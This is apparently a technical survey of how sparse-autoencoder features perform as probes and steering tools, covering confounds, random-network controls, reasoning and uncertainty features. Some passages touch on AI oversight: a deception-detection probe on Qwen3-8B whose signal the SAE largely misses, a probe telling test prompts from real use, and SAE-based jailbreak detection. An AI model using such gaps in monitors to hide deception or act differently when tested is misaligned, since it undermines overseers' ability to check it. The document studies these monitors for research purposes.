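A precise feature can fail when the inputs shift. One SAE feature identified "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of about 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase. In their earlier post, Kantamneni and Engels attributed this failure to the SAEs' mostly English training data. An ordinary probe can learn whichever direction in the activations best separates the examples, whereas an SAE probe can only use the features the SAE learned.

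### Many tokens and faulty labels

To detect properties spread over several tokens, Kantamneni and colleagues took each SAE feature's maximum activation over the text, as Bricken and colleagues had done. On a random sample of 60 datasets, this raised the share on which an SAE probe beat the last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%.

They then gave the baselines access to the whole text too, with an attention probe. If x_t is the model's activation vector on token t, the probe's output is

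Σ a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_s).

The attention probe learns two vectors: q determines how much weight each token gets, and v scores the property on each token. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. On one set of headlines, for example, the last-token baseline had an AUC of 0.987, while the best pooled SAE probe and the attention probe both reached 1.000. The three win rates correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they depend on only a few datasets.

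A second apparent advantage of SAE features was that they could expose wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Logistic regression on the full activations exposed them too. One SAE feature had an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences it fired on were labelled grammatical but plainly wrong, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. The sentences labelled grammatical that logistic regression most confidently called ungrammatical were also mostly wrong.

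The feature was still more accurate than the 128-feature probe on the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, and the probe was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and Engels had earlier explained the feature's advantage by saying that a single feature can't overfit to wrong labels. However, all three classifiers had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse than the others on the correctly labelled ones. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%. The feature's higher accuracy there therefore shows that its predictions match the faulty labels less often, but not that it is better at identifying grammatical sentences.

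### Reading the selected features

Even a less accurate detector could be more trustworthy if a researcher can see what it relies on. In a task to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the same feature was best for each of three news-topic tasks, with AUCs of about 0.99, and concluded that it responded to the length of the text.

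Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing spurious correlations in data. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a probe on Gemma 3 1B that could tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use, but most of the SAE features with the largest mean differences between the two kinds of prompt represented formatting. This suggests a spurious correlation in the data, though it doesn't prove that the probe relied on formatting. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, so none accounts for much of that direction.

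Dense probes can expose such cues too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression for ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of varied text, and its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that SAE features made the cue much easier to find, partly because a public website already has descriptions and example texts for many features. They also expect the check on the dense probe to miss a cue that is only the second or third most important.

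The descriptions can mislead. A language model described the period feature as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", and the length feature as mathematical or programming notation. In the "living room" task, Kantamneni and colleagues had another model rank the top eight features by how relevant their descriptions seemed. The feature it ranked last, described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved performance on shifted inputs in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, and failed in the third.

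A selected feature may also be specific to one SAE. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts. Fewer than 4% of features had a close match in the other SAE. A feature's name is more credible if a second SAE has a feature that fires on the same texts.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often support a feature's name with an explanation score, which measures how well a written description predicts where the feature fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores require a trained model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. One kind of copy used the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights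 with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the input and output embeddings.

In many settings, features from the random models had explanation scores similar to those from the trained model. The gap was smaller in larger models. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise as input, so that a word had no consistent vector from one occurrence to the next. The scores then fell to about chance.

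An untrained network can tell words apart, as the random BERT did. Features from the random Pythia models often fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "small", which is easy to describe. In deeper layers of the trained models, features fired on a wider range of words, and some still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the average score doesn't show what models learn, not that SAEs miss it.

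The same problem affects feature selection. Suppose half the texts in a sample are French, and the word "les" appears in 80% of the French texts and in none of the others. A feature that fires only on that word has an MI of 0.61 bits with the label "French". An SAE trained on a random network could contain such a feature too. A researcher who has only the trained model's ranking might attribute the score to a learned concept of French.

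To check this, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure on the random network, with the same texts, SAE training, number of candidates and ranking method. Each control addresses a different explanation:

| Control | What it replaces | If the score stays as high |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The labels | Chance could explain it |
| Random dictionary | The SAE's learned weights | It does not depend on what the SAE learned |
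| Random network | The model's learned weights | It does not depend on what the model learned |

If a feature only ties with a random network, its score is not evidence that the trained model represents French, although the model may still do so. The feature can still be useful, since detecting "les" helps to identify French.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested random dictionaries on a trained Gemma 2 2B. In their strictest version, random weights determined what each feature responded to, and training adjusted only the firing thresholds and the reconstruction. The best single feature for a concept, chosen by mean difference, predicted it correctly 65% of the time on average, compared with 70% for a fully trained SAE and 50% for guessing. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept.

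In a milder version, each feature's output direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The explanation score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. This version is a weaker control than it sounds, because the limit leaves each direction a lot of room to learn. A direction can stay within it and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start.

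*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) specified in advance that it would drop its claim about learned features if a random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on at least 8 of 16 comparisons. The random dictionary was an imperfect control because, although it matched the SAE's average number of active features, 11% of its features never fired on the calibration sample.

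### Accuracy in the 2026 comparisons

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers selected features by MI instead of mean difference. They chose 1, 20 or 100 SAE features by the MI between each feature's firing and the class, then trained classifiers on them for news topics, emotions and two kinds of review. During cross-validation they repeated the selection on each training fold, so the held-out examples could not influence the choice. They also trained probes on 20 random active features, to show what the ranking contributes, and on the full activations, to show what the selected features miss.

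Limiting both methods to one unit does not necessarily help the SAE. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared the best SAE feature for each class with the best single coordinate from a standard matrix decomposition, which involves no sparse training. The coordinate had the higher AUC in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838. These settings covered only nine combinations of model and task, and the two methods chose from different numbers of candidates.

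Kantamneni and colleagues tested most tasks on a single layer, and a commenter on their *Takeaways* post objected that a property might have a clean feature in another layer. Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* addresses this objection for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. On four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, SAE features did worse than linear probes on the full activations. The gap persisted across layers, with wider SAEs and with nonlinear classifiers.

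Rahman attributes the gap to SAE training, which rewards reconstructing the activations accurately, not preserving any particular property. *Decodability is Not Causality* describes a clear case in which an SAE misses much of what a published probe uses to detect deception in Qwen3-8B. The researchers split the activations into the part that the SAE reconstructs and the part that it misses, which supplied 74% of the probe's margin between the classes. Removing the SAE features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its answers on the reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original ones.

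Another commenter argued that even an ideal SAE, one that found every feature of the model exactly, might lose to a probe, which could happen if the label does not match any single feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this mismatch by using artificial data in which the labels are the true features, so an ideal SAE would score almost perfectly. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression, so at least some of the shortfall comes from the limitations of current SAEs.

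These results are compatible with the positive ones from Gallifant and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the studies differ in their pooling, feature selection, classifiers and baselines, so no single difference explains the disagreement. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, which is about finding personal data in text, also calls the value of SAE features for such tasks contested. But for a property that already has labels, the evidence favours starting with a dense probe, or an attention probe if the property is spread over many tokens.

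The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody yet knows which property to look for, because SAEs learn their features without labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, although no single SAE feature passed the tests for that property. But the SAE separated two properties of the detector signals, clean and auxiliary activity, that principal component analysis had merged.

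## Reasoning traces: a label mixed up with finished solutions

Many language models write out a reasoning trace, the working that leads to an answer, and researchers want to find the units that distinguish good reasoning from bad. Judging every step takes a lot of work, so they often use a substitute label, such as whether the final answer is correct or how much reward the solution earned in training. But correct solutions tend to be finished and well laid out, so a unit that detects only finished solutions will score well on either label.

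### A reward that varied with completeness

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used solutions from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples many attempts at each problem and rewards the better ones. Each solution had a reward between −1 and 3. They called a solution good if its reward was at least 2.0 and bad if it was at most 0.5. After removing refusals and very short or repetitive texts, they had 1,000 solutions of each kind. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on layer-22 activations from Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these solutions.

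They used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the classes. An example's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own class and b is its average distance to the other class. An average score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and an average near 0 means the classes overlap. The average was 0.005 with all the features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only features with individual scores above 0.1 and mapped these with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge that the selection produced this jump, since they chose features that separated these solutions and then measured the separation on the same solutions.

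They ranked features by mean difference, not mutual information (MI), to choose which ones to interpret. The differences were small, about 0.1 in either direction, and spread over many features. Of the two features they describe, one fired on terms from symbolic mathematics, such as "matrix" and "theta". The other fired on words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", and on some common function words.

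The two classes differed in more than the quality of their reasoning. Good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones, and 100% and 83%, respectively, properly closed the reasoning block. Nagilla and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone to see how far such differences could separate the classes:

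| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.84 |
| Text without answer and layout cues | 0.83 |
| Text without those cues or digits | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.60 |

They conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is finished, but the table supports a weaker claim. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and a boxed answer alone would give 0.65. Removing the cues hardly lowered the full-text score, but the remaining 0.83 may not reflect reasoning, because finished solutions probably differ from unfinished ones in many other words too.

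Nagilla and colleagues never scored the SAE features with completeness held fixed, so we don't know how well the features would still separate good solutions from bad ones. Their data would allow this test, since about 990 good and 690 bad solutions have a boxed answer.

They repeated the analysis with an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. Its best single feature had a silhouette of 0.059, so none passed the threshold of 0.1. They infer that the 0.79 came from fitting the SAE to this set of solutions. However, a feature that fired on every solution with a boxed answer and no others would score about 0.19, so the ordinary SAE did not yield a good detector even for this obvious cue. The reason may be how they combined the activations on each solution's tokens. They don't say which method they used, but averaging over hundreds of words would dilute a feature that fires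 only on the box.

### Conditional mutual information

MI is open to the same mistake as mean difference, because both are calculated only from the activations and the labels. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common, and complete solutions make up 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. A unit that fires exactly when a solution is complete then has

I(Z;Y) = H_b(0.7) − ½H_b(0.9) − ½H_b(0.5) = 0.881 − 0.234 − 0.5 = 0.147 bits.

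The real boxed answers, at 99% and 69%, happen to give the same figure.

Conditional MI measures what the unit adds once a third variable is known. With C for completeness,

I(Z;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Z,C).

In the example, 70% of solutions are complete, and 64% of those are correct, which leaves 0.940 bits of uncertainty about correctness. The other 30% are incomplete, and 17% of those are correct, which leaves 0.650 bits. The average is

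H(Y|C) = 0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650 = 0.853 bits.

The unit fires on every complete solution and never on an incomplete one, so its activation adds no information once completeness is known. H(Y|Z,C) is therefore also 0.853 bits, and the conditional MI is zero.

For comparison, imagine a "working unit" that fires on 80% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, whether or not they are complete:

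| | Completeness unit | Working unit |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rate | 40 points | 40 points |
| MI with correctness | 0.147 bits | 0.125 bits |
| MI with correctness, given completeness | 0 bits | 0.102 bits |
| MI with completeness, given correctness | 0.734 bits | 0 bits |

The two units tie on mean difference, MI ranks the wrong one higher, and conditional MI reverses the order. The last row is a useful second check. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to define invariance. A response to one property is invariant to another if, with the first held fixed, it carries no information about the second.

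*FiLoRA* (2026) ranks groups of features by their MI with the labels in three real datasets and finds that MI alone cannot separate the features that matter from spurious ones. The problem is greatest when the label records only where a text came from. Morise scores SAE features by their MI with a label for which of two datasets a text came from, so any difference between the datasets, including topic and layout, can raise a feature's score.

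### Other remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to match the examples, for instance by keeping only complete solutions. The completeness unit then fires on all of them, and its MI falls to zero. But matching discards data, and here the result covers only complete solutions. Matching is also hard with several confounds, because each correct solution needs an incorrect counterpart that matches it on all of them.

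Conditional MI keeps all the data but divides it into groups, and small groups inflate the estimate. For a yes-or-no unit and label, the average excess is about G/(2N ln 2) bits, where G is the number of groups and N the number of solutions. Four yes-or-no confounds make 16 groups, so with 200 solutions the excess is about 0.058 bits, compared with 0.004 without groups. Shuffling the labels within each group gives the score expected by chance. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, with the confounds as the baseline, is more practical for confounds that are hard to divide into groups, such as length.

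Conditional MI also depends on measuring the confound accurately. If the completeness labels are wrong for a random 10% of solutions, the completeness unit still has 0.062 bits of conditional MI with correctness, over 40% of its original score. A boxed answer is an imperfect sign of completeness, since a model can box a guess halfway through a solution.

Minimal pairs change one property and leave the rest of the text alone. A researcher could introduce a sign error into a correct solution and carry it through to a wrong boxed answer. This would not change the completeness unit's activation, but it should change the activation of a unit that tracks valid working. The edit may have side effects, and errors written by a researcher may not resemble those a model makes.

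A researcher can also test the unit on data where the confound is reversed, so that 50% of correct solutions and 90% of incorrect ones are complete. MI alone would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the association, and the completeness unit would still score 0.147 bits. But the completeness unit's AUC as a detector of correct answers would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, while the working unit's would stay at 0.70. Such data may be hard to collect.

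All four remedies work only for confounds the researcher has thought of, just as negative examples rule out only the rival properties they include. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response to color that looks like a response to ripeness because the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe. Randomly varying the conditions helps, but they note that it can't remove the risk completely.

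Controlling for a confound can also remove part of the property being studied. A model may leave a solution unfinished because its reasoning has gone wrong. Completeness is then partly a result of good reasoning, so holding it fixed discards some of the evidence about reasoning quality. A similar problem may arise in *GeoSAE* (2026), which looks for SAE features related to Alzheimer's disease in a model of brain scans. Without a correction for age, nearly every feature appears related to the disease, so the method removes the variation that features and diagnosis share with age. If the disease progresses as people get older, this may also remove some of the disease's real signal.

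Controlling for a variable can even create a link where none existed. Suppose half the solutions are correct, half are short, these properties are independent, and a solution is complete if it is either correct or short. A unit that detects short solutions has no MI with correctness, but it has 0.19 bits conditional on completeness, because a complete solution that isn't short must be correct. Researchers should therefore report scores with and without the control, and explain why they believe the controlled variable is a confound and not a consequence of what they are looking for.

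### How much do activations add to the text?

A model's activations can predict correctness well while adding little to what its text already shows. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a Qwen3 model's solution to a hard mathematics problem was correct. The probes had an AUC of 0.81 for both the 4- and the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that used only eleven properties of the text, such as the number and length of its sentences and the position of the answer, reached 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

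The probes' advantage was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for counting it. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text properties still improved prediction, so the activations contained some information that those properties missed.

They also tried to locate the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, meaning that new attempts from that point almost never reached the right answer. No single probe did better than guessing a late step from the trace's length alone.

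Activations also contain a lot of information about surface form. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE with one set of features for each step of a trace. These features predict a step's length and first word almost perfectly. If valid steps differ from invalid ones in either respect, some features will score well on validity for that reason.

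### Do "reasoning features" follow particular words?

Other researchers look for reasoning features by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since reasoning traces are full of words such as "wait" and "but". They tested whether the selected features respond to anything besides such words.

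For each feature, they took the maximum activation over 64-token passages. The fixed length prevents longer texts from having more chances to activate the feature. They compared these maxima between reasoning traces and ordinary web text using Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the within-class standard deviation, and kept the top 100 features. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

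They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary text. Activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 45% to 90% of features, depending on the combination. This is a low threshold, especially since they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, in 23% to 66% of features.

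For each of 248 features that did not react to inserted words, a language model proposed what the feature might detect and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original traces. Others were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

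The standard was strict, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and few features of any kind respond to every expression of an idea and to nothing else. The result of zero would be more convincing if the same procedure passed features whose meaning is undisputed.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favor cue words. Suppose the activations during reasoning consist of a cue of strength a in one direction, plus variation of total strength b spread evenly over n other directions. In their simplified model, a sparsity penalty λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue component has size a, while each of the others has a typical size of only b/√n. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 100, the SAE preserves 64% of the cue's squared strength and about 1% of the rest. A real SAE could do better by learning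 features for common combinations of those directions, so the model shows how the bias could arise but doesn't establish how large it is.

### Evidence that the features matter

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue that a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason has reasoning features. They chose ten words that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, and scored SAE features by how much of their activation fell close to those words. A penalty lowered the score of features that responded to only a few of the ten. After reading examples and checking which words each feature made more likely, they judged that 46 of the 200 highest-scoring features represent reasoning.

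This selection starts from words, so it can't rule out that the features follow those words. Galichin and colleagues got better evidence by comparing the reasoning model with the original Llama model, before its reasoning training. They trained SAEs on different combinations of model and text, and looked for close matches to the 46 features. They found matches for 4% of the features when the original model processed reasoning traces, and for 51% to 60% when the reasoning model did. A feature that merely detected "wait" should also have appeared in the original model, since the word was in the same texts. The difference suggests that the features depend on what the model learned in reasoning training, although they could still represent a new response to the same cue words.

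Galichin and colleagues also steered the model by amplifying individual features while it solved problems. One feature made the traces 13.7% to 20.5% longer on three benchmarks and slightly improved the results on each. Another raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7% and made the traces slightly shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of four problems. On MATH-500, the best feature raised the score from 93.2% to 95.4%, but the researchers had picked most of the features for this test because those features did well on the same benchmark.

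Ma and colleagues had no such success when they steered three features in Gemma-3-12B. Two of them lowered the AIME score, and all three lowered the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but a fall of 24.3 points is not minimal. They had chosen these features by Cohen's d, so the failure doesn't refute the results for the 46. Ma and colleagues also tested the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but again chose the features by their own method. Of those features, 59% to 77% reacted to inserted words.

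Longer reasoning under steering is weak evidence by itself, because damaging a model can also make it write more. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the three most active SAE features in another DeepSeek-R1 model while it was reasoning. The output became 107% to 454% longer and much more repetitive. For one feature, words such as "wait" and "maybe" became more frequent, as if the model were reflecting more, but only 0% to 10% of the solutions still had a boxed answer.

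Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting share features. Alternatively, the model may have got stuck repeating itself and never given an answer. In that case, suppressing the features would lower accuracy by leaving solutions unfinished, and the drop would not show that the features represent reasoning.

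## Correctness, uncertainty and steering: whether informative features change the output

A feature that seems to track correct answers may instead track the model's confidence, because models tend to be right more often when they are confident. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate correctness from confidence. They then suppressed the sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features they found to see whether the model's answers changed.

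### Four groups of answers

They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and they left out the middle half. This gave four groups:

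| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

C differs from A in uncertainty, since both contain right answers, and B differs from A in correctness, since both contain confident answers. In each comparison, Patel and colleagues kept the features that were more active in C or B than in A, with p < 0.05 on a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The table lists features that passed both tests as "mixed", which Patel and colleagues call "confounded".

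| | Uncertainty only | Incorrectness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed | C against A | B against A | both |
| Features in Llama | 700 | 255 | 102 |
| Features in Gemma | 7,766 | 3,778 | 934 |
| Largest difference, in standard deviations | over 6 | under 0.8 | under 0.8 |

A feature can pass such a test and still have low mutual information (MI) with the class label. Suppose a feature's activations are normally distributed within each of two equally common classes, and the class averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 examples of each class, the feature would almost always pass, but its MI is only about 0.007 bits.

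Some features will also have passed by chance. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features unrelated to correctness, about 250 would pass at p < 0.05 with a difference in the right direction, about as many as the incorrectness features found in Llama. Whether a feature was classed as an incorrectness feature also depended heavily on the entropy cutoffs. When they split the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category, compared with 90.2% of the mixed ones.

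Comparing B with A holds confidence only roughly constant. Within the confident quarter, wrong answers probably still have somewhat higher entropy than right ones, so a feature that tracks only uncertainty could pass both tests and count as mixed.

### What suppression changed

Patel and colleagues suppressed a feature by subtracting its contribution from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested up to five features per layer in each category, choosing those with the largest differences.

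Suppressing incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. In Llama, suppressing 137 of them one at a time changed accuracy by an average of −0.03 percentage points, and for 68% of them accuracy was practically unchanged. In Gemma, the average change across 195 features was −0.01 points.

Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.21 points in Llama and 8.70 in Gemma. But of the 160 uncertainty features Patel and colleagues tested in Llama, 63 could be suppressed individually without lowering accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together reduced entropy with little change in accuracy. Their conclusion that uncertainty features are essential is therefore too broad.

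The comparison between the two categories is also between an average and a worst case. Llama's worst case was in its last layer, which feeds directly into the output. Suppressing a strongly active feature there removes a large vector, whatever the feature represents. A fair control would suppress other features in the same layer with similar activations. Patel and colleagues used random features as a control only for the mixed category, and did not match those features for activation strength.

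For the mixed features, they first screened out any that lowered accuracy or failed to lower entropy when suppressed individually. They then suppressed the remaining ones together on about 7,000 new questions:

| | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Llama | random, same screening | 61.96% | 0.818 |
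| Gemma | none | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |
| Gemma | random, same screening | 67.63% | 0.528 |

Patel and colleagues describe mixed features as harmful to the model's output, but had already screened out those whose removal did damage. When they screened only for lower entropy, 86 of Llama's 102 mixed features passed, and suppressing these together cut accuracy by 10.78 points. The gain in Gemma is a net 14 questions.

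Lower entropy isn't necessarily an improvement either, since Llama's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. An entropy of 0.205 is what a model would have if it gave one option a probability of about 95% or more on every question, yet Llama still got 37% of them wrong.

### Significant, informative and used

The mixed features were the best at predicting correctness. Three of them, from one layer of Llama, had an AUC of 0.787. When the model answered only if a classifier on these three features gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right. But the entropy of the model's output predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUC of 0.805. The three features may therefore reflect the same uncertainty inside the model. Patel and colleagues could check this by testing whether adding the features to entropy improves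 the prediction.

Classifiers trained on the incorrectness features did little better than chance, so the features that did nothing when suppressed were also nearly useless as predictors. This result shows only that a statistically significant feature can be inert. The features that Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe relied on are better evidence that a feature with high MI can be inert, since removing them changed few of the model's answers.

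Accuracy is also a coarse measure of what a feature does. If suppressing a feature turned 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy would stay the same. Measuring changes in the probability of each option would reveal such effects, but would still miss a feature that matters only when the model writes more than one token, such as one that makes it add a caveat.

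Suppressing features only at the last token can miss effects at earlier tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) covers 548 cases in which zeroing one feature (ablation) had a non-negligible effect on the model's output. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final position, so a probe that read only that position showed no effect. When the probe and the ablation gave the same direction for an effect, the probe typically overstated its size by a factor of 7.5 to 11.

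### Responding to a word and producing it

Suppression tests whether the model relies on a feature, and steering tests the effect of strengthening it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's output direction to the activations while the model generates text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the features that respond most clearly to a word are rarely the ones that make the model produce it.

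For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its output direction promotes most when they applied the model's final layer to it directly. They then computed two scores:

- **Input score.** The share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list.
- **Output score.** The increase in the probability of the best-ranked token on the list when they strongly amplify the feature after the words "In my experience,". A small correction accounts for the token's rank.

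One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was near zero. Amplifying it never made the model write about anything primary, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to the right strength made the model write fluently about hair.

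Across 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Features in between mostly scored low on both. MI does not distinguish features with high input scores from those with high output scores. A feature that fires on the word "hair" and one that fires just before the model writes it would both have high MI with the label "mentions hair".

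Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test favours the output score, because both count the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model grades the text from 0 to 2, is more independent. On AxBench, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare with AxBench's published SAE results of 0.191 and 0.140, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

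A good description is only weak evidence that a feature will be useful for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and scored their interpretability by how accurately descriptions of their features predicted where those features fire. The rank correlation between this score and steering performance was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.52% on average compared with selecting by output score, and among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance disappeared.

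An informative feature can also have the wrong effect. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated people, places and other entities the model knows from ones it doesn't, with an AUC of 0.814. Steering with it was meant to make the model better calibrated, but made it hallucinate instead.

### A label that described only the contexts

Steering at a single strength can make a feature's label look more accurate than it is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, therefore varied the strength and added either one feature, several features together, or a random direction.

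They ranked features by how much more active they were, on average, in a model's typical answers to introspective questions than in other text. One highly ranked feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active in passages such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered the model while asking it questions about its identity:

| Strength of steering | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
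|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature made disclaimers rarer, which is evidence against the feature causing them. At +500, the model instead wrote like a philosopher contemplating "the nature of thought". But most of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard check for broken text flagged none of the answers at +500, but it looks only for very short answers and simple loops.

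The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is clearer. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a feature with a similar label, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was about as varied as before. The label accurately describes where the feature fires and fits the fall in disclaimers, but it doesn't account for the switch to "we".

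How often this happens is unknown. A search through 50 highly ranked Qwen features found no other convincing case, but Qwen's text tended to break down at the steering strengths that changed its style. The labels also came from the researchers' own sample of answers, and a wider range of texts might have produced better labels.

### Steering by the response of the divergence

Morise uses the information in firing rates to design a steering vector, with better results. It estimates how a small push would change the difference between the model's current firing rates and those in a set of target texts, rather than simply taking the features with the highest MI.

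The difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of each feature's firing, summed over all features. For a single feature this equals its MI with the label "current or target". Let p be a feature's current firing rate, m the average of its current and target rates, w its input direction, and v the vector to add. Morise approximates the change in p as

β p(1 − p)(w · v),

where β is a constant. The feature's divergence then changes by this amount multiplied by

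½ log₂[(1 − m)/m] − ½ log₂[(1 − p)/p].

A feature can have high MI but respond very little to a push. The table compares two invented features that receive the same small push towards firing, with β set to 1:

| | Nearly absent feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Current firing rate | 0.1% | 30% |
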